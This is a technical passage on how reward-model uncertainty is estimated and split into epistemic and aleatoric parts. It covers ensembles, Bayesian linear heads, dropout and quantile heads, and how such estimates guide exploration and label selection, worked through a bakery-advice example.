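| C: bread by subscription | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The middle column is epistemic variance. The right-hand column is outcome randomness plus rater disagreement, so even with perfect estimates, a developer couldn't tell that the labels for A vary because of the weather and those for B because of the judges. Separating these two sources still requires several judges to rate each outcome. In practice, estimates also mix the two columns, and how much they do depends on how the developer builds them.

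### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task. Each of the K models reads the same advice and returns a reward r_k. The developer uses their average r̄ as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty:

u² = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (r_k − r̄)²

If five models give bread subscriptions rewards of −0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 and u² is 0.80.

Training five large language models from scratch is expensive, so developers usually start from one pretrained model and vary something smaller. The design that needs the least compute keeps the pretrained model fixed and uses it to turn the advice into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Several small networks, called heads, then each convert the embedding into a reward. *RewardUQ* tested 20 such heads. It also tested eight low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the language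 model's layers, which let ensemble members differ in how they represent the advice as well as how they score it. A third source of variety is bootstrapping, which gives each member a different random sample of the data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member, so every member learned from about half the data.

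These choices affect what the spread measures. Suppose the records contain nine labels for beach stalls, each with a noise variance of 0.90, and each member learns the average of the labels it sees. If every member sees all nine labels, they agree exactly, so the spread is zero even though the epistemic variance is 0.10. If each member sees a random half, their averages differ with a variance of about 0.10, which matches the epistemic variance. Real networks start from different random weights, so they differ somewhat even when trained on the same data, but that difference may not match the epistemic variance.

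The random starting weights matter most for unfamiliar advice, because training overrides the initial differences between heads only where data are plentiful. *RewardUQ* includes an optional penalty that preserves these differences by keeping each head close to its starting weights. The spread for advice that nobody has tried therefore depends partly on how the developer set the starting weights and the penalty.

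Bootstrapping helps least where there is least data. If the records contain only two subscription bakeries and both happened to score 0.9, every ensemble member trained on either of them learns 0.9. The members' predictions for subscriptions may then be very close, even though a third bakery could have scored differently, because resampling only reuses the two scores already in the records.

Comparisons cause a further problem, because adding a constant to all of a model's rewards changes none of its predicted preferences. Three members could give A rewards of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and B rewards of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The standard deviation is 2 for each piece of advice, yet all three members agree that A is better by 1. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls rewards towards zero, and calls this a crucial step that developers often overlook. A developer who only needs to choose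 between A and B can instead measure the spread of the difference between their rewards.

### Why noisy labels widen the spread

Label noise also increases an ensemble's spread. With n labels for an action and a noise variance of v, the spread of a well-built ensemble is roughly v/n. If the outcome variance for action A doubled to 1.60, the noise variance would rise from 0.90 to 1.70. With nine labels, the spread would rise from 0.10 to 0.19, but with 900 labels it would only rise from 0.001 to 0.002. The spread should rise, because noisier labels give less information about the average and leave more epistemic uncertainty.

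The spread becomes misleading when the members memorise individual labels. A large network can fit every stall's result exactly by using incidental details, such as the name of the beach. Its prediction for a new stall then depends on which past stall the new one resembles. In the extreme case, each member copies a different past label, and the spread approaches the full noise variance of 0.90 however many labels there are, so it mostly measures the effect of the weather. This problem is a particular risk for developers who wait a year for each label, because they are likely to train a large pretrained model on a few hundred results.

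### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head replaces the many models with a formula. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z:

r = θᵀz

Before training, the developer assumes that the weights θ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, many values of θ remain plausible. The Laplace approximation describes them with a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights, whose width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that point. For comparisons this gives

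H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

posterior variance of the reward: u² = zᵀH⁻¹z

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected options. The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the judge's choice. The matrix H measures how much information the comparisons provide about each direction in the embedding space.

*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in setting w to 1 for every comparison, so that updating H with new data takes little computation. The variance then depends on which options the judges compared but not on their answers, since swapping z⁺ and z⁻ doesn't change H. Suppose λ is 0.1 and subscriptions have their own direction, of length 1, in the embedding. Their variance is 10 before any comparisons with other advice, 0.11 after nine comparisons and 0.01 after a hundred, whether the judges were unanimous or evenly split. This keeps outcome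 randomness and rater disagreement out of the estimate. But the true w never exceeds 0.25, so setting it to 1 at least halves u wherever the data outweigh the initial assumption.

The formula also takes the embedding as given. If the language model gives a bread subscription nearly the same embedding as an ordinary bread sale, thousands of records from bakeries that sell only over the counter make H large in that direction, so the estimated uncertainty about subscriptions is small. The estimate therefore covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves out the possibility that the embedding groups the wrong things together.

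### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. Developers normally use it only during training, to discourage memorising. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on afterwards, run the same advice through the network many times, and use the standard deviation of the resulting rewards as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* tested a version with 20 runs that trains the policy directly on comparisons instead of training a separate reward model. This version computes the reward from how much more probable an answer is under the trained policy than under the original one.

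The variance estimated with dropout depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. If one connection contributes 1 to the reward, dropout removes it with probability p and otherwise scales it up by 1/(1 − p), so that the average stays at 1. The variance of its contribution is p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 when p is 0.1, whether the network learned the connection from ten labels or ten million. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that dropout estimates don't generally shrink as data accumulate. Dropout may still rank some predictions as less certain than others, but its variance isn't a reliable measure of epistemic variance.

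### Mean-and-variance heads

A mean-and-variance head outputs two numbers for each piece of advice, a mean μ and a variance s². If the label is a number R and the developer trains by maximum likelihood, the loss is, apart from a constant,

Loss = log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

A larger s reduces the penalty for a miss but increases the first term. The loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared miss. For both A and B, that is 0.90 if the mean is right. If the mean is wrong by 0.5, the best s² rises to 1.15, because the model's own error adds to the average squared miss just as noise does. If a network memorises its labels, its misses on the training data are tiny, so s² shrinks towards zero and understates the noise.

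*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, URM, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. URM predicts a mean and a variance for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of the attributes, but the uncertainty is the unweighted sum of their variances. Noise in the verbosity scores therefore counts in full toward the uncertainty, even if verbosity has little effect on the reward.

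Lou and colleagues' ensemble, URME, contains three such models trained with different random seeds. One of its measures is the largest disagreement between the members' rewards. The other is the largest variance any member predicts, which Lou and colleagues describe as covering both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They count differences between people and day-to-day changes in one person's preferences as aleatoric.

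The choice of training loss can make the predicted variance meaningless. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random reward from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared distance from the label. On average, that loss equals (μ − R)² + s², so training always pushes the predicted standard deviation s towards zero, and it did become very small in their experiments. This version still scored higher than the maximum-likelihood version (92.9 against 91.7) on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. A high accuracy score is therefore no evidence that a model's uncertainty estimate is good. The researchers used the maximum-likelihood version for their experiments on uncertainty.

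They then checked whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, using multiplication of large random numbers. The disagreement between members rose, and so did the variance that each member predicted. But the three multiplication examples printed in the paper all have correct answers, so raters with a calculator would have little to disagree about. The higher variance probably reflects the model's ignorance, although Lou and colleagues call this estimate aleatoric. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know whether people disagree about Sunday opening, but not for the main purpose of Lou and colleagues, which is to discard unreliable predictions. Accuracy on 2,000 held-out prompts improved when they kept only the predictions with low uncertainty.

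### Quantile heads

A quantile is the value below which a given share of labels falls. A quantile head predicts several of them, which describes the distribution without assuming that it is normal. For a share τ and a prediction q, the loss on a label R is

τ × (R − q) if R is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − R) if R is below it

With τ at 0.9, a prediction that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when 90% of labels fall below the prediction q.

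*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles of attribute scores. A separate layer predicts each quantile from the fixed embedding, and a second network computes a weight for each attribute from the question and averages the quantiles with those weights. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Most of that gain probably comes from training on attribute scores, because ArmoRM, which is the same size and also uses attribute scores but predicts a single number for each, scored 90.8.

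Quantiles are more informative than a variance when raters split into groups. If 60% of raters value Sunday opening at +1 and 40% at −2, the quantiles below 40% are −2 and those above 40% are +1. A normal distribution would show only a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. A stall that earns +1 in a dry summer and −2 in a wet one produces the same quantiles if 60% of summers are dry. Dorka states that the method covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so quantiles for subscriptions based on just two bakeries could look as precise as those for stalls.

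Evenly spaced quantiles can also miss rare outcomes. For the supermarket bid, which succeeds 5% of the time, the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% are all zero, so their average is zero instead of the true mean of 1.0. A developer who expects a few large successes or disasters needs quantiles much closer to 0% and 100%, and enough results to estimate them.

Averaging the quantiles of different attributes introduces another error. Suppose half the judges score Sunday opening 1 for profit and 0 for the owner's rest, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every judge's overall score is 0.5. But each attribute has a low quantile of 0 and a high quantile of 1, so the averaged quantiles are also 0 and 1, which wrongly indicates that the judges disagree about the overall score.

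### The margin between two rewards

The margin is the gap between two predicted rewards, and it needs no extra training. The developer converts it to a probability p with the Bradley–Terry formula and treats probabilities near 50% as uncertain:

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

If the probabilities are well calibrated, they reflect everything that makes the judge's choice hard to predict, including outcome randomness, rater disagreement and missing knowledge. A margin of zero gives an uncertainty of 0.25 whether the two options are well studied and equally good, the judges are evenly divided, or the model has no relevant data. A large margin doesn't prove that the model has relevant knowledge, since a single model can extrapolate confidently to advice it has never seen. *RewardUQ* notes that the margin describes uncertainty about the preference but not about the rewards themselves.

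### Noise in the preference or in the reward

With comparisons, the developer must also decide where the randomness enters the model. *RewardUQ* sets out two options in its appendix. In the first, each piece of advice has a fixed reward, and the judge's choice is like the toss of a coin weighted by the Bradley–Terry formula. This is Bernoulli noise. All randomness belongs to the preference and none to the reward, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic by assumption. *RewardUQ* adopts this option because it is more common. In the second, each reward is itself random, with a normal (Gaussian) distribution around its mean, and the coin toss comes afterwards:

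R(A) ~ N(r(A), s²(A)), R(B) ~ N(r(B), s²(B)), P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

This Gaussian noise pulls the overall probability of preferring A towards 50%.

In the earlier example, the results of two pieces of advice differ by 1 on average and each have an outcome variance of 0.80, so judges prefer the better one about 68% of the time. With Bernoulli noise, the only effect of luck is to shrink the estimated gap to 0.77, and the model outputs no variance. With Gaussian noise, the model can recover the gap of 1 and represent the luck in s². Rater disagreement would likewise shrink the gap under Bernoulli noise and could be included in s² under Gaussian noise.

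However, the 68% alone doesn't determine the gap and total variance in the Gaussian version. A gap of 1 with a total variance of 1.60 fits, and so does a gap of 2 with a total variance of about 14. Comparisons with other advice can narrow the choice if the assumption of normal noise is right, and measured results such as profit narrow it more directly.

If a model assumes Bernoulli noise, enough comparisons bring the uncertainty about the stall's reward close to zero, even though any single summer may still go badly. Outcome noise can even reduce the reported uncertainty. Under the full Laplace formula, 100 comparisons without outcome noise leave a standard error of 0.23 on a gap of 1. With outcome noise, the gap shrinks to 0.77 and the standard error falls to 0.22, although the uncertainty relative to the gap rises from 23% to 28%. A family that can't afford one bad year needs an estimate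 of outcome randomness, which no ensemble trained under the Bernoulli assumption provides.

Neither option corrects the ranking of the supermarket bid, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and can move a preference close to 50% but not past it.

### How well the estimates predict errors

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble shows where the ensemble is likely to be wrong. They used people's comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. So that they would know exactly how noisy the labels were, they first trained an "oracle" model on the full dataset and drew artificial labels from its predicted probabilities. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data and compared the disagreement within each ensemble with how far its predictions were from the oracle's.

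The rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so spread explained at most about 13% of the variation in error ranks. Bootstrapping made no statistically significant difference. The models' overall probabilities matched human choices well, so their total uncertainty was well calibrated even though the epistemic part was poorly estimated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

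Later work supports that explanation. *RewardUQ* found that the starting model matters a great deal, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) states that building reward models on the same pretraining data limits their diversity, as Gleave and Irving had supposed. But separate starting points don't always make models diverse. Young's eight small networks agreed almost perfectly on a question that their training data contained no information about.

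The spread of an ensemble also doesn't show beliefs that all its members share. *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment*, a review on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that spread between models reflects modelling choices, not an AI's internal uncertainty about its environment. A language model might have learned from its reading that customers often cancel subscriptions after a few months, and every ensemble member could inherit the same doubt about whether a customer will stay. Their rewards would then agree, so the spread would be small.

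*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is a broader comparison that covers head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit computation, they tested adapter ensembles and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the final test was RewardBench.

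Each method gives a reward r and an interval r ± βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Its ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset.

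Model size and the starting model had the largest effects. Methods that use a fixed embedding did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. With general-purpose starting models, adapters and dropout did better, because they train more of the network. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

The advice to start from an existing reward model may not suit a developer who wants to predict outcomes a year ahead, because a model trained on millions of immediate judgments may have an embedding that captures what makes advice sound good rather than what makes a shop prosper. *RewardUQ* also didn't test any of the estimates in policy training, so its ranking doesn't show which one would best prevent overoptimisation.

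The ranking score also has a weakness on disputed questions. If 60% of raters prefer Sunday opening, a model with no epistemic uncertainty about this share should give a narrow interval around a gap of about 0.4. It would then count as confidently wrong on 40% of the labels. The model could improve its score by widening the interval to include rater disagreement, but the interval would then no longer measure only epistemic uncertainty.

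### Testing whether the parts are separate

Charpentier and colleagues propose four requirements for uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning. An agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall as it trains longer in one environment and be higher in environments very different from that one. An agent that chooses actions by drawing from its epistemic distribution should learn from less data and perform better in new environments than one that draws from its aleatoric distribution.

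They tested four methods on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Dropout and ensembles failed the first two requirements. Their epistemic estimates rose or didn't settle during training, and they were poor at recognising states made of random noise. Only an evidential network, which bases its uncertainty on how much training data lies near the current state, gave estimates that fell with training. Dropout and ensembles did meet the other two requirements, so an estimate can have the wrong size and still help an agent choose what to try. The tests are harder in one respect than ordinary reward modelling, because these agents learn from targets that change with their own predictions.

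Another test is whether the supposedly separate estimates rise and fall together. The high correlations that Kirchhof and colleagues cite come from such a test. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods for image classification. They split total entropy into expected entropy and mutual information for the 12 methods that allow it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method.

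Even accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty and noise can be correlated. If every kind of business advice had nine labels, its epistemic variance would be about a ninth of its noise variance, and perfect estimates of the two would have a rank correlation of 1. Mucsányi and colleagues allow for some correlation because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore less well learned. They estimate that the unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45, so most methods do mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

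In the benchmark, a measure of how far an image lies from the training data had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ordinary uncertainty of a single classifier. This is encouraging, but the distance measure was trained on the same kind of distorted images used in the test, and its advantage vanished on stronger distortions. Most methods' estimates also had rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with disagreement among human annotators, which the benchmark uses as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Photographs have no later outcome, so the benchmark can't show whether a method separates rater disagreement from randomness in outcomes.

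A developer can test this on old business records. The table shows how correct estimates for beach stalls should respond to three changes, starting from nine independent labels:

| Change | Outcome variance | Rater variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as many labels of the same kind | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Extra luck with a variance of 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
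| A more varied panel of judges | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The developer can run all of these checks without waiting another year. For the first change, the developer can train on a tenth of the records and then on all of them. To add luck, the developer can add the same random amount to every rating of an outcome, because a different amount for each rating would look like rater disagreement. New judges can rate the old outcomes. A method with only one noise estimate should return the sum of the outcome and rater columns. If adding luck raises its epistemic estimate by much more than the table allows, the ensemble is probably memorising labels.

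Random multiplication problems are an easy test of whether an uncertainty estimate detects unfamiliar advice, because they are so unlike business advice that almost any distance measure could flag them. For a more realistic test, the developer can remove every record of one kind of advice, such as home delivery, train on the rest, and compare the uncertainty estimate with the actual error on the removed records, then repeat this for other kinds of advice. With 20 kinds, chance alone produces rank correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a correlation of 0.36, the best that Gleave and Irving found, would be weak evidence that the estimate predicts errors at all. The developer would need about 30 kinds to distinguish that correlation from zero.

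## Choosing what to explore and which labels to collect

The most useful trials and ratings for exploration reduce epistemic uncertainty about advice that might be the best. Total variance doesn't identify them, because it is the same (1.00) for beach stalls (A), Sunday opening (B) and bread subscriptions (C).

### What ten labels buy

As in the earlier calculation for C, n independent labels with a noise variance of s² reduce an epistemic variance of v to

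1 / (1/v + n/s²)

For A, the existing data give a precision of 1/0.10 = 10, and each new label adds 1/0.90, or about 1.1. For C, the existing data give a precision of only 1.25, and each new label adds 5. After ten new labels, A therefore still has almost half of its original epistemic variance, while C has only about 2%.

A smaller variance is useful only if it can change the recommendation. Suppose the developer collects labels for one kind of advice and none for the others. The estimated mean of that advice will shift by a random amount with standard deviation τ, where τ² is the fall in its epistemic variance. If the estimate starts d below the best alternative, the expected improvement in the recommendation is

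τ φ(d/τ) − d Φ(−d/τ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution.

| Advice | Epistemic variance now | After ten labels | Expected gain for each later owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.09 |
| B: open on Sundays | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.09 |
| C: bread by subscription | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

Ten labels on D remove more variance than ten on A, but they are worth only a third as much because D starts 0.30 behind and is unlikely to take the lead. For C, the first label is worth 0.27 and the other nine together add only 0.03.

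### The noisy-TV problem

To encourage exploration, many reinforcement learning methods give the agent a bonus for prediction error, on the assumption that poor predictions indicate unfamiliar places. The bonus fails when some events are impossible to predict. An agent can stay in front of a television showing random static and collect the bonus forever, because watching never improves its predictions. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

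An assistant with the same bonus would favor volatile ventures and contested questions. The expected squared error of its prediction for a new label is the total variance, so the bonus starts at 1.00 for A, B and C. After ten labels for each, the bonus is still 0.95 for A and B but only 0.22 for C. The assistant would therefore recommend subscriptions less as it learned about them, but it would keep recommending beach stalls and Sunday opening.

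Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, subtract the noise from the bonus. Their network predicts the agent's next observation with a mean-and-variance head. The bonus is

squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. They first tested it on pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. Without the subtraction, the random pairs kept a much larger bonus. With it, both kinds of pair eventually earned the same.

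In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. With this action available, an agent with the ordinary bonus visited far fewer places, while an agent with the corrected bonus was hardly affected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with random pictures, and the corrected bonus outperformed three other exploration methods. Two of those methods did better when there was no noise.

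In the game Bank Heist, banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and returns, which can trap an agent that gets a bonus for prediction error. One such agent learned to drive in and out continually. It scored higher than the corrected agent, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. A developer therefore can't judge how well an agent explores by its results.

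Subtraction works only if the noise estimate is right. For C, the correct noise variance is 0.20, which leaves an average bonus of 0.80, equal to the epistemic variance. But if the model attributes all its early errors to noise, it predicts a variance of 1.00 and the bonus for subscriptions disappears. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where they matter most for exploration. Individual errors are also too noisy to rely on. For A, a single squared error has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the epistemic variance is only 0.10. A developer who gets a few labels a year cannot average out that noise the way an agent in a game can over millions of steps.

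Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead of error:

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

A separate network estimates the expected error from the previous model's record. Static produces a large error in both models, so its bonus is about zero. For C, one label reduces the expected squared error from 1.00 to 0.36, so the bonus is log(1.00/0.36), or 1.02. For A, the same calculation gives 0.01. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions that include normal noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

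On the handwritten digits, their bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and favoured the random pairs for a while. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions, agents rewarded for learning progress visited 1,434 positions when a wall showed static and 1,340 when one action triggered a random picture. No other method tested reached as many in either case, though one was slightly ahead without noise. In a driving task without noise, an ensemble covered 91% of the possible states and learning progress covered 77%. With noise, the ensemble covered 61% and learning progress 67%, but this difference may be chance because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

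The learning-progress bonus is delayed when outcomes are. The developer can't measure how much a subscription pilot improved the predictions until the year is over and they have retrained the model. The method therefore can't select the first pilot, because that requires predicting how much a label will improve the predictions before collecting it.

### Scoring a label in advance

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which takes its name from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), makes such a prediction. Let θ be a hypothesis about the rewards and y the judge's choice in a proposed comparison. The best comparison is the one that is expected to reduce the entropy of θ the most:

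score = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

Calculating this directly would mean updating the model for both possible answers to every proposed comparison. But the score is the mutual information between θ and y, which is symmetric, so it also equals

score = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

This form needs only predicted probabilities. In an ensemble, H(y) is the entropy of the members' average probability, and the other term is the average of their separate entropies. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes a high score as a sign that possible models confidently disagree.

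If a lot of data shows that judges split evenly between two kinds of advice, every member of the ensemble predicts 50%, so the score is zero.

The five members of the earlier ensemble gave subscriptions rewards of −0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7. If they all give cheaper flour 0.3, their probabilities of preferring subscriptions are 27%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 80%. The average probability is 54%, which has an entropy of 0.69. The members' separate entropies average 0.62, so the score is the difference, 0.07. A developer who chose comparisons by total entropy, or by how close the prediction was to 50%, would see almost no difference between this comparison and the coin toss.

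BALD gives a coin toss a low score only if the model has learned that the outcome is random. Ensemble members that have memorised different past results will disagree even about a fair coin, which raises the score. BALD also gives equal weight to information about every reward, including the rewards of advice nobody should follow.

### When noise differs between actions

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs information against the cost of obtaining it. In its simplest form, it chooses the action with the lowest value of

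(expected shortfall)² / information gained

The shortfall is how far an action's true mean is expected to lie below the highest true mean. In the original method, the information is about which action is best. A version that is easier to calculate uses information about the action's own mean. With normal beliefs and noise, one label provides

½ log(1 + v/s²)

The highest of the four true means is about 1.04 on average, which is above every estimate because at least one estimate is likely to be too low. The expected shortfalls and ratios are then:

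| Advice | Expected shortfall | Information from one label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.44 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
| B: open on Sundays | 0.44 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
| C: bread by subscription | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

C has the lowest ratio. If beach stalls were as predictable as cheaper flour, with a noise variance of 0.05, one label would provide 0.55 of information and A's ratio would fall to 0.35, slightly below C's. Two popular alternatives are optimistic methods, which choose the action with the highest plausible mean, and Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the model's posterior and chooses the best action under it. In both, the next choice depends on the epistemic variance but not on the noise, so lowering the noise wouldn't change how likely either method is to try a beach stall.

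The simple version also has a weakness, because it counts information about any mean. It therefore ranks D, cheaper flour, ahead of A, even though D is much less likely to be the best advice.

Some exploration is needed even when estimates look unfavourable. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that a policy can give up too early on little-explored answers that may be valuable. An assistant that stopped recommending subscriptions after one bad pilot would have this problem. Zhang uses past preference data to calculate a bonus for uncertain answers.

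### Active selection compared with random choice

Some of the largest reported reductions in the number of labels needed come from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study. The researchers had a small language model write 100 answers to each question, selected two of them, and asked a simulated rater, a reward model built on a much larger language model, which was better. When they selected the pairs by double Thompson sampling, which draws two hypotheses from an ensemble and takes the best answer under each, they needed only about a tenth of the 30,000 comparisons required with random pairs to reach the same performance.

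They also tried selecting the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions differed most. This worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that this method collected information even when it didn't help find good answers. The result supports weighting uncertainty by its effect on the decision.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, returned to selecting the pair with the most disagreement, but drew the candidates from a policy updated after every 64 comparisons. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a 100-head ensemble, training on fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons matched standard training on 200,000. Part of this gain came from the frequent updates rather than the choice of pairs. Their figure of a thousandfold saving for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

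The simulated raters in both studies followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward models were also based on, so real people may be harder to learn from. The simulated raters also answered immediately. Collecting 20,000 comparisons 64 at a time takes about 310 rounds, which would take about 310 years if each round took a year.

Savings have been smaller with labels from real people. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used people's comparisons of summaries. On Reddit posts, BALD did no better than random selection, as Gleave and Irving had found with their ensembles. It scored each prompt individually when choosing a batch, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Melo and colleagues added a term that favours prompts unlike those already selected. The combined method needed 33% fewer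 labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. They warn that the added term could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered widely in the embedding space, which would be another noisy-TV problem.

More recently, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active over random selection with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each round of labelling and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection. However, active selection did prevent some large losses of general ability in one small model, Gemma-2B, when the researchers trained it to be harmless.

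Oh and colleagues' rule selects the questions on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. However, neither criterion measures epistemic uncertainty. Answers can vary because there are many good ways to phrase the same advice, and a large gap means the model already expects a clear winner. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that large gaps can expose errors early in training but stop helping once the reward estimates are more accurate. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against this rule but weaker evidence against selecting by epistemic uncertainty.

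*ActiveDPO* also predicts that selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. For instance, if every kind of advice in the running example resembled A or B, any label would provide about 0.05 of information, so it would hardly matter which ones the developer bought. Active selection is worthwhile when a few labels are far more informative than the rest, as labels for C are.

### Planning for results that arrive a year later

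The assistant makes many recommendations before the first result comes back, so if it scores them using only completed outcomes, its scores stay the same all year. An assistant that advised forty bakeries a week would recommend subscriptions to about 2,000 of them before learning how the first one turned out.

The developer can avoid this by counting pending labels as if they had already arrived. With normally distributed noise, the remaining variance depends on the number of labels but not on their values, so the developer can calculate it in advance. For example, three pilots will leave C with an epistemic variance of 0.06.

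*BatchBALD* (2019) applies the same principle to mutual information. Ordinary BALD adds up the separate scores of the labels in a batch, while BatchBALD calculates how much information the whole batch provides. For ten subscription pilots, the separate scores add up to 8.0, but the joint score is only 1.9 because the later pilots mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. A mixed batch of three subscription pilots, four beach stalls and three Sunday openings is therefore better. It improves the recommendation to each later owner by about 0.35 if the results are independent, compared with 0.30 for ten subscription pilots.

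The developer must also choose between more outcomes and more raters. Suppose that running one pilot for a year costs as much as ten ratings. For the price of 110 ratings, the developer can then have either of these designs:

| Design | Sampling variance for A | Sampling variance for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten outcomes, one new rater each | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Five outcomes, twelve new raters each | 0.16 | 0.03 |

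The best number of raters per outcome is roughly

√((cost of an outcome / cost of a rating) × (rater variance / outcome variance))

which is about one for A and nine for B.

A pilot must start a year before anyone needs the result, but judges can rate a finished outcome within days. So the developer can start the pilots now and order extra ratings later, once the first ratings show how much the judges disagree. BALD works well for choosing these later ratings because the model can learn from one batch before the developer chooses the next.

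The comparisons that score as most informative may be hard to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting queries only for their informativeness can produce unnatural ones, such as comparing a very bad course of action with an irrelevant one. A judge who has to compare a failed subscription scheme with a stall that closed after a storm may answer almost at random, which makes the label noisier and less useful than its score suggested.

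A developer can collect some new labels without running a new pilot. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) extends BatchBALD to censored records, which end before the event of interest has occurred. The developer may have similar records of bakeries that started selling subscriptions and then stopped reporting, and could phone the owners and learn within a week how the year ended.

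An owner who must decide in three months can use eight-week figures as a surrogate. At best, these figures would reduce C's epistemic variance from 0.80 to 0.60, which would be worth 0.13 to that owner.

### Noisy actions with high stakes

A developer who avoids noisy labels may neglect the decisions that matter most to owners. New shops, large loans and supply contracts have unpredictable results, and mistakes about their average value are expensive. Mutual information doesn't reflect the cost of these mistakes, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If a hotel chain faced the same four choices with every amount ten times larger, all the variances would be 100 times larger, but the mutual information from one label for A would still be 0.05.

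The value of information does depend on scale, because it is the expected improvement in the decisions the labels affect, minus the cost of the labels. Before costs, ten labels for A are worth 0.09 to each later bakery owner and would be worth 0.9 to each hotel. So they may be worth buying for hotels, even though the results are just as noisy relative to the stakes.

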